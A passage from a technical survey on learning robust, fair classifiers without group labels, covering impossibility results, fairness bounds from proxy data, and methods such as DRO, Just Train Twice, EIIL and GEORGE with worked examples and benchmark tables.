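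The failure is hard to detect from training accuracy. EIIL's training accuracy was 72.5% on CMNIST and 74.0% on MCOLOR, but its test accuracies on the two differed by almost 50 points.

### Separating the properties of an input without labels

Another possible approach is to learn a disentangled representation, with one number per property, and then ignore the number that captures the bias. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that learning such a representation is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. Their setting provides even less information than Lin and colleagues', because the learning method doesn't see task labels either.

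Suppose that $d > 1$ independent factors $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ generate the data, with density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. The theorem says that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ from the range of $z$ to itself such that, for all $i$ and $j$,

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \ \text{ almost everywhere}, \qquad P(z \leq u) = P(f(z) \leq u) \ \text{ for all } u$$

The first condition means that changing any one of the original factors changes all the new ones. The second means that the new factors have the same distribution as the original ones. For example, if $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent standard normal variables, then so are $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt{2}$, although each mixes both originals. A method given only the generated images can't determine which pair produced them, and a representation that separates one pair mixes the other.

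Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six methods. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick good models without labels. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of disentanglement don't always agree.

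Locatello (2021), in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, reports that labels for only 0.01–0.5% of the data were enough to train and identify disentangled representations on the datasets tested, even when the labels were imprecise.

### How far the data can narrow down a fairness gap

Without group labels, even measuring the gap between groups defined by a protected attribute can be impossible. Suppose an auditor has a lender's decisions and the applicants' addresses, as well as census data on race by address, but no dataset containing both race and decisions. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) proved in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that even unlimited data from two such sources generally can't determine the difference in approval rates between two groups if the proxy attributes $Z$, such as the address, leave both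 race and the decision uncertain for some share of applicants.

The data do give a range. For a group $a$ and decision $\hat{Y}$, the share of people with a given $Z$ who both belong to the group and get approved must satisfy

$$\max\{0,\ P(A{=}a \mid Z) + P(\hat{Y}{=}1 \mid Z) - 1\} \leq P(A{=}a, \hat{Y}{=}1 \mid Z) \leq \min\{P(A{=}a \mid Z),\ P(\hat{Y}{=}1 \mid Z)\}$$

Adding up these limits over all values of $Z$ gives the smallest and largest gaps that fit the data.

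*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of how wide the range can be. Two neighbourhoods have 100 loan applicants each, and in each the lender approves group $b$ slightly more often than group $a$.

| Neighbourhood | Group $a$ | Group $b$ | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 70 applicants, 70% approved | 30 applicants, 80% approved | 73% |
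| Low income | 30 applicants, 20% approved | 70 applicants, 30% approved | 27% |

The lender approves 55% of group $a$ and 45% of group $b$, a gap of 10 percentage points. An auditor who knows only each neighbourhood's make-up and overall approval rate, and assigns everyone to the local majority group, would estimate a gap of 46 points.

With the bounds, the auditor can work out that between 43 and 70 of the approved applicants in the high-income neighbourhood belong to group $a$, and between 0 and 27 of those in the low-income one. Group $a$'s approval rate is therefore between 43% and 97%, and the gap is between −14 and +94 points, so the auditor can't tell which group has the higher approval rate.

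Chen and colleagues propose counting each applicant as a fractional member of both groups, for example 0.7 of a member of $a$ and 0.3 of a member of $b$. In this example, the method gives a gap of 18.4 points, which is closer but still wrong. With enough data, it gives the right answer if decisions are independent of group membership among people with the same $Z$. They aren't here, because the lender treats neighbours from the two groups differently.

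The gap can sometimes be determined exactly even when individual people's groups remain unknown. In another of their examples, the neighbourhoods have the same make-up as before, but the lender approves everyone in the high-income one and nobody in the low-income one. The true gap is 40 points. Assigning everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group gives an estimate of 100 points, but the bounds narrow to exactly 40. Kallus and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the proxies perfectly predict either the group or the outcomes.

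On real data, the width of the range depended heavily on the proxies. Kallus and colleagues used county and income as proxies for race in 14,903 American mortgage applications. Their intervals all contained the true gap, but they were wide, and none ruled out a gap of zero. They also studied an algorithm that recommends high or low doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Their proxies there were genetic variants, which are closely related to both race and the right dose. The bounds were narrower and showed that the algorithm was less likely to recommend a high dose correctly for Asian patients than for others. Even with these proxies, the direction of the gap between white and black patients remained unclear.

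### Using time, place or other extra information

One way around Lin and colleagues' theorem is to use information beyond the inputs and task labels. Their own method, ZIN, uses auxiliary information $Z$ about each example, such as when or where someone took a photograph. It learns a function $\rho$ that divides the examples into $K$ environments according to $Z$, and solves

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\{\omega_k\}}\ R(\omega,\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega,\Phi) - R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega_k,\Phi) \right]$$

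Here $\Phi$ extracts the features, $\omega$ is a classifier shared by all environments, and $\omega_k$ is a classifier fitted to environment $k$ alone. $R$ is the loss on all the data, and $R_{\rho^{(k)}}$ is the part from environment $k$. If a separate classifier does better than the shared one, the features relate to the label differently in that environment. ZIN searches for the division into environments that makes this penalty largest, while the model learns features that keep it small.

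Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN identifies the true signal if $Z$ meets two conditions and some technical assumptions hold. $H(Y \mid \cdot)$ denotes the uncertainty that remains about the label $Y$ once the quantities after the bar are known.

- For every division $\rho$, $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$. Once the true signal is known, the auxiliary information must reveal nothing more about the label.
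- For each spurious feature $X_s^k$, some division satisfies $H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \geq C$ for a constant $C > 0$. The feature's relationship with the label must therefore change between some of the environments.

ZIN can fail if either condition is broken. The first condition rules out anything that directly causes the label or results from it. It also rules out using the label itself or giving each training example its own weight, as EIIL does to form its environments.

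In a simulation, Lin and colleagues made the spurious correlation vary along one map coordinate but not the other. ZIN's accuracy in the worst test environment was 77.2% when it used the first coordinate and 16.8% when it used the second. They also trained models on satellite land-cover data from outside Africa and tested them on data from Africa. Accuracy was 66.1% when ZIN used location, 62.5% when it used climate and 58.3% with ordinary training. They say climate gave a weaker result than location because climate itself helps predict land cover, which breaks the first condition.

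Auxiliary information can also take work to collect. On CelebA, where the task was to detect smiling and the bias attribute was sex, ZIN used other annotations of the photographs, such as whether the person was young or wore glasses. With seven of these annotations, its worst-case accuracy was 67.3%, compared with 47.6% for ordinary training and 75.0% for IRM with sex labels. With only one annotation, ZIN did no better than ordinary training.

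The first condition is also hard to check because it refers to the true signal, which the user is trying to find. Choosing time or place requires knowing something about how the data arose.

### When environment labels are not enough

Even perfect environment labels don't help if the environments are too similar. If $X_2$ agreed with the label 85% of the time in both of the environments above, it would look as stable as the true signal. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove more generally, for a linear model with normally distributed data, that if the spurious features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, no amount of data is enough to identify the true signal. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) likewise relies on differences between environments to identify which predictors are invariant.

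Zhou and colleagues measure these differences with a number $\gamma$. Under further conditions, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the data, $k$ the number that carry the true signal, and $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of environments. Halving $\gamma$ therefore quadruples the data required, so a few very different hospitals may be more useful than many similar ones. In their simulations, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of true features that a method found from 20% to 100%.

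They also show that some problems may be solvable in principle but not in a reasonable time. For certain datasets, an exhaustive search would find the true signal, but any fast algorithm that found it would also solve another problem they assume to be hard. This result is about the worst case and depends on that unproved assumption. They describe several kinds of structure that make a fast solution possible, such as a true signal that involves only a few features.

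### The assumptions that methods make

Without auxiliary information, users must make an explicit assumption about the bias. In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) try to find the minimum assumptions needed for graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds. First, the relationship between each spurious part of a graph and the label must differ between at least two environments. Second, the same part, true or spurious, must have the stronger relationship with the label in every environment.

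They say the second assumption resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample, but it isn't enough by itself. In the first explanation the spurious feature is stronger in both environments, and in the second the true signal is. Both explanations meet the assumption, so a user also needs to know which kind of feature is stronger. Chen and colleagues' method further assumes that an added helper model will pick up the spurious part.

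Most methods without group labels rely on at least one of the following.

| Assumption | Methods that use it | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model learns the bias first | Learning from Failure, EIIL, Just Train Twice | The true signal is easier to learn, as in MCOLOR |
| Errors concentrate in the harmed group | Distributionally robust optimisation, adversarially reweighted learning, Just Train Twice | Many errors come from wrong labels or unusual examples |
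| Groups form clusters in the model's features | GEORGE | The clusters reflect something else, such as lighting, or the groups overlap |
| Topic is irrelevant to the task | Methods that use topic models, which sort texts by words that tend to occur together | Posts on some topics really are angrier |

The two-feature example shows how the first two assumptions can fail together. A model that relies on $X_2$ gets 15% of the examples wrong. If $X_2$ is spurious, these are the bias-conflicting examples, and giving them more weight helps. If $X_2$ is the true signal, they are noise, and giving them more weight pushes the model towards the spurious feature $X_1$, which agrees with the label in three-quarters of them.

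The assumption about topics involves a judgement about the task that developers can't derive from the data. If people really are angrier when they write about vaccine mandates, the topic is useful evidence about a new post, but a developer may still decide that the model should classify each post by its own wording.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems rule out a method that works on every dataset without assumptions, but a method may still succeed on data that meet a particular assumption. For example, EIIL's 67.2% on CMNIST is an improvement over ordinary training. Locatello and colleagues similarly say that their theorem doesn't make disentanglement impossible in practice, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit.

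How often real datasets meet each assumption is an empirical question. Lin and colleagues built MCOLOR to show that failure is possible, so it isn't evidence of how common such datasets are. The theorems also don't cover methods that use knowledge from outside the training set. A model pretrained on other data might already have learned that a bird's species doesn't depend on the photograph's background, which it couldn't learn from the training set alone.

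Group labels used for tuning are outside information too. In the two-feature example, a small validation set with group labels would show whether a model's worst-group accuracy was closer to 75% or to zero. The impossibility theorem therefore doesn't apply to a method tuned this way.

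## Experiments that reweight the examples a model gets wrong

Some methods use a model's errors in place of group labels, assuming that the errors are concentrated in the harmed group. They differ in how they weight the examples and whether the weights change during training.

### A guarantee for groups that nobody has identified

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) used distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) for this purpose in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. The developer doesn't need to know what the groups are or how many exist, only a lower bound $\alpha$ on the smallest group's share of the data.

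A simple version of DRO minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss of the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove in *DORO* that no group with a share of at least $\alpha$ can have an average loss above the CVaR. A group with a share of exactly $\alpha$ has the highest possible average loss when it consists of those examples. A larger group must also include other examples, and their losses can't raise the average above the CVaR.

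Suppose a model has these losses on ten examples:

| Example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The average loss is 0.6. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the CVaR is the average loss of examples 8, 9 and 10, which is 1.4. A group of examples 7, 9 and 10 has an average loss of 1.3, and a group of examples 6 to 10 has an average loss of 1.02. Example 10 alone has a loss of 2.0, but the guarantee doesn't cover it because a group of one has a share of only 0.1.

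Hashimoto and colleagues used a different version, based on the chi-square divergence. It minimises the worst average loss over all reweightings $Q$ of the training data $P$ that stay within a fixed distance of it:

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_Q\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \int \left(\frac{dQ}{dP}-1\right)^2 dP \leq \left(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)^2$$

One such reweighting puts all the weight on a single group that makes up a share $\alpha$ of the data. Its distance from the training data is $1/\alpha - 1$, which is within the limit as long as the group is no more than half the data. The worst case therefore covers the smallest group and any larger one.

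In the example, the worst allowed reweighting puts 77% of the weight on example 10 and 23% on example 9, for an average loss of 1.86. This bound is looser than the CVaR of 1.4, and Zhai and colleagues prove that the chi-square bound is never the tighter of the two. They also give an equivalent form that is easier to use in training:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\eta}\ \sqrt{1+\left(\tfrac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)^2}\ \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\left[(\ell(\theta;Z)-\eta)_+^2\right]}+\eta$$

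The subscript $+$ means that negative values count as zero, so examples with a loss below the threshold $\eta$ have no influence. The others count according to the square of the amount by which their loss exceeds $\eta$. Here the best $\eta$ is 1.14, so the model would learn from only two of the ten examples at this step.

### What happens when users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues were concerned about systems that companies retrain on data from their own users. If a speech recogniser works badly for people with a certain accent, some of them stop using it. The next version then has less data from them and may work even worse. The researchers model the number of users in group $k$ at round $t$ as

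$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k$$

where $R_k$ is the group's average loss, $\nu$ is the share of users who stay at that loss, and $b_k$ is the number of new users.

In their simulation, two groups each gained 1,000 new users per round, and users left in proportion to the error rate. One classifier was accurate for both groups, but the best classifier for either group alone was no better than chance for the other. Ordinary training was at first about equally accurate for both groups. Random fluctuations then made one group slightly smaller, the next model fitted the larger group better, and the gap grew. In most runs, the smaller group's accuracy dropped rapidly after about 300 rounds. With DRO, it stayed at about 80%.

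The researchers also tested an autocomplete system for tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. A thousand crowd workers each retyped ten tweets with the system's help, then rated it and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used the answers to simulate how the user population would change. DRO raised median satisfaction for the African-American English tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who stayed from 70% to 85%. It made the results for Standard American English slightly worse. The researchers assigned each worker a dialect, so the ratings may differ from those of people who normally write in it.

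Hashimoto and colleagues call their method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions. The examples with the highest losses may not correspond to the groups that have historically faced discrimination.

### Letting a second network choose the weights

DRO can put a large weight on any example with a high loss, however isolated it is. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, restrict this by having a second network choose the weights. It sees an example's features $x_i$ and task label $y_i$ and produces a number $f_\phi(x_i,y_i)$ between 0 and 1. The two networks train in turn on the same objective, which the main model $h_\theta$ minimises and the second network maximises:

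$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_\phi(x_i,y_i)\,\ell(h_\theta(x_i),y_i), \qquad \lambda_\phi(x_i,y_i) = 1 + n\,\frac{f_\phi(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_{j} f_\phi(x_j,y_j)}$$

The 1 in the weight ensures that every example contributes to the loss, and dividing by the sum stops the second network from increasing the loss by making all the weights larger.

A small second network protects against outliers because it can't raise the weight of one example alone. A linear one gives similar weights to examples with similar features and labels. To raise the weight of one mislabelled example, it has to raise the weights of many similar examples that the main model classifies correctly, and doing so adds little to the loss. If the errors are concentrated among examples with similar features, raising all their weights adds much more. Lahoti and colleagues warn that a larger network could overfit to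 outliers, and a linear one worked best on their fairly small datasets.

The experiments tested the method on Adult, COMPAS and LSAC, a dataset on law school admissions. The measure was AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The table shows the lowest AUC of any group.

| Method | Group labels in training | Adult | LSAC | COMPAS |
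|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 0.867 | 0.790 | 0.674 |
| DRO, tuned for overall AUC | No | 0.869 | 0.683 | 0.616 |
| Adversarially reweighted learning | No | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.658 |
| Weighting by group and task label | Yes | 0.877 | 0.784 | 0.678 |

The experiments used no group labels for tuning either, so they test fully label-free mitigation. The gains over ordinary training were small, at 1.4 points on Adult and 0.8 on LSAC, and the method did 1.6 points worse than ordinary training on COMPAS. DRO did much worse than ordinary training on two of the three datasets.

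The researchers suggest that the method failed on COMPAS partly because the other features reveal little about the groups. A linear model predicted race with 61% accuracy on COMPAS, compared with 90% on Adult and 94% on LSAC. However, it predicted sex more accurately on COMPAS (78%) than on LSAC (58%), so weak links between features and groups can explain only part of the difference in results. The researchers also suspect that noisy labels contributed.

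Some of the gain on Adult may have little to do with demographic groups. Only 23% of the people in the dataset have a high income, and the second network learned to correct this imbalance between the task labels by giving high weights to everyone with a high income, including those the model already classified correctly.

### Training one network to be biased

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, looked specifically for examples that conflict with a spurious correlation. They observed that such a correlation does harm only when the bias attribute is easier to learn than the task. They coloured images of the ten digits so that 99% of the images of each digit had that digit's typical colour. A network trained on these images to recognise the digits scored 50.3% on test images without the correlation, compared with 96.4% for one trained on unbiased data. When the task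 was to recognise the colour, the correlation with the digit made almost no difference.

In the harmful case, the network's loss falls quickly on the typical examples and only later on the exceptions. The method uses this difference by training two networks at the same time. The first uses a loss that exaggerates the tendency to learn easy examples:

$$\ell_{GCE} = \frac{1-p^q}{q}$$

Here $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, this loss multiplies each example's influence on training by $p^q$. With $q = 0.5$, an example with $p = 0.81$ keeps 90% of its influence, while one with $p = 0.04$ keeps 20%. The network therefore learns mainly from examples it already predicts well.

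The second network uses the ordinary loss but gives each example the weight

$$W = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B+\ell_D}$$

where $\ell_B$ is the biased network's loss on it and $\ell_D$ is the second network's. For instance, a waterbird on land might have a loss of 3 in the biased network and 1 in the second, which gives a weight of 0.75. For a waterbird on water, losses of 0.05 and 0.45 would give 0.1.

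When 99.5% of the training digits had their typical colour, this method raised accuracy on balanced test data from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which used the colour labels, reached 59.7%. On CelebA, accuracy on bias-conflicting examples rose from 52.5% to 81.2%, close to group DRO's 83.4%. The gain depended on exaggerating the first network's bias. With 99% typical colours, the full method scored 74.0%, but a version whose first network used the ordinary loss scored 49.9%, no better than ordinary training.

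### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a simpler procedure. They train a model normally for a limited time and collect the training examples it gets wrong, which they call the error set. They then train a new model on data in which each of these examples appears several times. They have to stop training the first model early because a large network would eventually memorise the exceptions and leave the error set empty.

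They compared the two methods with CVaR DRO and group DRO on four datasets. The one not described above, CivilComments, consists of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. Its bias attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic group, such as Muslims or women. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
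|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR DRO | No | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. All these results depend on group labels in the validation data, and tuning by average accuracy instead reduced the method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 62.5%. Just Train Twice also lowered average accuracy, from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA. The result on CivilComments is less impressive than it looks, because balancing toxic and non-toxic comments works about as well as group DRO there.

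Liu and colleagues then used the group labels to check what was in the error sets. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), but these made up only 19.1% of its roughly 260 images. More than half of the images were of waterbirds on water, for which the spurious correlation gives the right answer. The researchers think the model got these wrong because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the training data.

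Removing these apparent mistakes, the waterbirds on water, from the error set reduced worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the set with a random one from the same group left accuracy almost unchanged, at 86%. The method therefore seems to work by changing the balance between groups, not by finding especially informative images.

This may also explain why CVaR DRO did worse. It keeps recalculating which examples have the highest losses, so the groups that get extra weight keep changing. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land among the upweighted examples varied between 1% and 10% during training. Updating the error set of Just Train Twice every 10 or 20 epochs (passes through the data) reduced worst-group accuracy to 77.1% and 72.1%, respectively. With updates every 50 epochs, it was 88.6%.

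### Turning errors into environments or groups

Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) uses a model's errors to divide the data into environments. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) describes its two stages. In the first stage, EIIL takes a reference model, usually trained in the ordinary way, and gives every training example a probability of belonging to the first of two environments. It adjusts these probabilities so that the reference model's features relate to the label as differently as possible in the two environments. In the second stage, it trains a new model with a method that needs environment labels, such as invariant risk minimisation (IRM).

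The earlier example with two features shows why this can work. Suppose the reference model relies on $X_2$, the stronger feature. The most extreme division puts the examples where $X_2$ agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. $X_1$ agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments, so the new model relies on $X_1$, the stable feature. If $X_2$ is the true signal, the same division leads EIIL to discard it, as happened on MCOLOR.

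*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), which introduced EIIL, reports that the method beat IRM trained with real environment labels on coloured digits when 25% of the task labels were wrong. With fewer than 10% wrong, ordinary training performed well and EIIL failed, because shape was then a better predictor than colour and the reference model no longer made the errors that EIIL relies on. EIIL also improved worst-group accuracy on CivilComments without group labels. How to choose a good reference model is still an open question.

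Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025), in *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning*, use a model's confidence to form groups. Their method, GERNE, trains a biased model and ranks the examples within each class by the probability it gives to the correct label. The lowest-ranked examples become the inferred minority group and the rest the majority. GERNE then draws two batches of data, one with the usual mix of these groups and one with a more even mix, and trains on

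$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{less biased}} + \beta\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{less biased}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{biased}})$$

With $\beta = 0$ the model learns from the more even batch alone. Increasing $\beta$ gives the minority more influence, and can give it more than the majority has. In Waterbirds, for example, 5% of waterbirds are on land. If the groups were known and the more even batch had a share halfway between 5% and 50%, $\beta = 1$ would have the same effect as a 50% share, and $\beta = 1.2$ the same effect as about 55%.

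With group labels used only for tuning, GERNE reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.2% on Waterbirds, 86.3% on CelebA and 71.0% on CivilComments. Without any group labels, it still beat ordinary training by a wide margin on the two image datasets, Waterbirds (89.9% against 69.1%) and CelebA (74.2% against 57.6%), but not on CivilComments (63.1% against 63.2%). The Waterbirds result benefits from that dataset's balanced validation set.

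The inferred minority can be incomplete and still improve accuracy. In a test on coloured digits, Asaad and colleagues used only about 28 of 55,000 images as the minority. All 28 were real exceptions, out of 249 in the dataset. Accuracy was about 70%, twice that of ordinary training.

### High losses with other causes

The main objection to all these methods is that wrong labels and unusual examples also cause high losses. If 5% of the labels in the Waterbirds training set were wrong, about 240 images would be mislabelled, about as many as are bias-conflicting. Most of the mislabelled images would probably end up in Just Train Twice's error set.

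Hashimoto and colleagues raised this problem themselves, and Zhai and colleagues tested it on COMPAS. On the original data, two versions of DRO were unstable and less accurate than ordinary training, both on average and for the worst group. Zhai and colleagues then trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. On the remaining data, DRO was stable and accurate. When they randomly flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training did only slightly worse, but DRO did much worse and became unstable again.

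Removing high-loss examples also removes people who are hard to classify for other reasons, so the first half of this experiment doesn't prove that wrong labels caused the problem. The flipped labels are better evidence because the researchers knew those labels were wrong.

Lahoti and colleagues ran a similar test on Adult, with $\alpha$ set to 0.2 for DRO. Their method and DRO performed almost equally well for women until more than 20% of the labels were wrong, after which DRO deteriorated sharply. Their method also got worse, since it can't distinguish a wrong prediction from a wrong label, but the limited second network seems to have made it more resistant to wrong labels.

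The loss that Learning from Failure uses for its biased network makes the method vulnerable to mislabelled examples. According to *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022), this loss was designed for data with wrong labels, because it fits the clean examples first and memorises the mislabelled ones slowly. Mislabelled examples should therefore keep a high loss in the biased network and so get a high weight in the second network.

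### Dropping the worst examples

Zhai and colleagues' fix, DORO, discards a small fraction $\epsilon$ of each batch with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. If we drop example 10 from the ten above, the CVaR falls from 1.4 to 0.94. This helps if example 10 has the wrong label. But if the label is right and the example belongs to a group with examples 7 and 9, that group's average loss is still 1.3, and the CVaR is no longer an upper bound on it.

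The theory reflects this loss of protection. When some of the data are outliers, Zhai and colleagues prove only that the worst group's loss is at most three times the trimmed CVaR, or below a second limit that grows with the share of outliers. In their experiments, DORO improved worst-group accuracy in every comparison with DRO:

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
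| CVaR DRO | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR DRO with trimming | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| Chi-square DRO | 67.3% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| Chi-square DRO with trimming | 69.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% |

The researchers again used group labels to choose the settings, including how much to trim. On CelebA, with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.2, dropping 0.5% of the examples worked best, and accuracy for the worst group fell when they dropped too many. The smallest group makes up about 0.8% of that dataset, so slightly too much trimming could remove most of the group the method is meant to protect. A developer without group labels would struggle to notice this. Zhai and colleagues tried several ways of choosing a model without group labels and found none satisfactory.

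*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) applies this approach to survival models, which predict the time until an event such as a patient's death. The method sets aside the highest-loss share of the data as outliers and minimises a weighted CVaR on the rest.

*Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes VFair, which spreads the extra weight more evenly. It reduces the variance of the losses while keeping the average loss low. Example $i$ gets the weight $\lambda + (\ell_i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the losses and $\lambda$ is at least $\mu/\sigma$. In the ten-example case, with $\lambda$ at this minimum, example 10 would get a third of the total weight instead of the 77% it gets under chi-square DRO. VFair made models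 fairer on regression tasks but usually not on classification tasks, and all the experiments above use classification.

### Harm that doesn't show up as a high loss

None of these repairs helps when the labels are biased against a group. Suppose 60 of 100 loan applicants from one group would repay, but loan officers approved only 30 of those 60, and a model is trained to predict the officers' decisions. A model that reproduces every decision makes no errors on this group by that measure, so the group's examples get no extra weight, even though the model rejects 30 people who would have repaid. A model that approved all 60 would appear to make 30 mistakes, and reweighting would push it towards rejecting those 30 applicants.

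Zhai and colleagues and Lahoti and colleagues flipped labels at random, not more often for one group, so their noise tests don't cover this situation. A lender would need evidence other than the officers' decisions to detect it, such as whether rejected applicants repaid loans from other lenders.

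## Experiments that use clusters in place of group labels

Reweighting by error can miss a group whose labels are biased, such as loan applicants whom officers wrongly rejected. Clustering sorts examples by similarity instead of error, so it could still find these applicants if their features resemble one another. A lender could then aim for equal approval rates across the clusters, a goal that doesn't rely on the officers' decisions being correct. But this helps only if the clusters correspond to the groups that matter.

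The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Turn each example into a list of numbers, called an embedding, often taken from the last hidden layer of a trained network.
2. Cluster the examples separately within each task label. Clustering them all together might only separate the task labels.
3. Treat each cluster as a group.
4. Train a model with a method that normally needs group labels, such as group DRO.

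### An example with eight photographs

Suppose a training set has eight photographs of waterbirds, six over water and two over land. Embedding A mainly reflects the background colour, and embedding B mainly reflects how much of the frame the bird fills. To keep the example simple, each embedding is a single number.

| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
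| Background | Water | Water | Water | Water | Water | Water | Land | Land |
| Embedding A | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Embedding B | 2 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Clustering with embedding A puts photographs 1 to 6 in one cluster and photographs 7 and 8 in the other, which matches the true groups. Clustering with embedding B separates the small birds (1, 3, 6 and 7) from the large birds (2, 4, 5 and 8), with one land photograph in each cluster.

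If the model has a loss of 0.2 on each water photograph and 2.0 on each land photograph, the clusters from embedding A have average losses of 0.2 and 2.0. Group DRO then concentrates its weight on the land photographs. The clusters from embedding B both have an average loss of 0.65, so group DRO favours neither, and the land photographs keep a quarter of the total weight.

The silhouette score, a common measure of cluster separation, compares each example's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. The best score is 1. Both clusterings score 0.90, so the shape of the clusters doesn't show which embedding is better.

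### Clustering a model's own features

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version of this method called GEORGE. It trains an ordinary model, clusters that model's features within each class, and then trains a new model using group DRO with the clusters as groups.

They chose the model's own features because its final layer receives no other input. If two groups in a class had the same distribution of features, the model would be equally accurate on both. A difference in accuracy therefore means the features at least partly separate the groups.

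The experiments used two image datasets besides Waterbirds and CelebA. In U-MNIST, the model must distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the researchers removed 95% of the 8s from the training data. In ISIC, it must distinguish benign from malignant skin lesions. About half of the benign images contain a coloured patch, which makes them easy to recognise, so the group of interest is the benign images without one. The table shows performance on the worst group, measured by AUC on ISIC and by accuracy on the other datasets.

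| Dataset | Ordinary training | GEORGE | Group DRO with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
| CelebA | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
| U-MNIST | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| ISIC, no patch | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.923 |

The GEORGE team used no group labels for training or tuning, although on Waterbirds and CelebA they borrowed settings that Sagawa and colleagues had chosen for group DRO. They also ran two baselines, group DRO with random groups and group DRO with the task labels as groups. On CelebA, GEORGE did poorly even compared with these baselines, so the clusters probably contributed little to its gain there.

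GEORGE selects the final model by its accuracy on the worst cluster of the validation data. The worst cluster's score was usually closer than the overall score to the worst true group's score. It was higher than the true group's score on Waterbirds and CelebA, and lower on U-MNIST and for the lesions without a patch. With ordinary training on Waterbirds, accuracy was 97.3% on average, 76.8% on the worst cluster and 63.3% on the worst true group.

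The Waterbirds validation set is artificially balanced, so Sohoni and colleagues reweighted it to match the training data. GEORGE's worst-group accuracy was 76.2% with this reweighting and 83.3% without it. A method that uses the balanced validation set therefore has a large advantage.

### How closely the clusters matched the true groups

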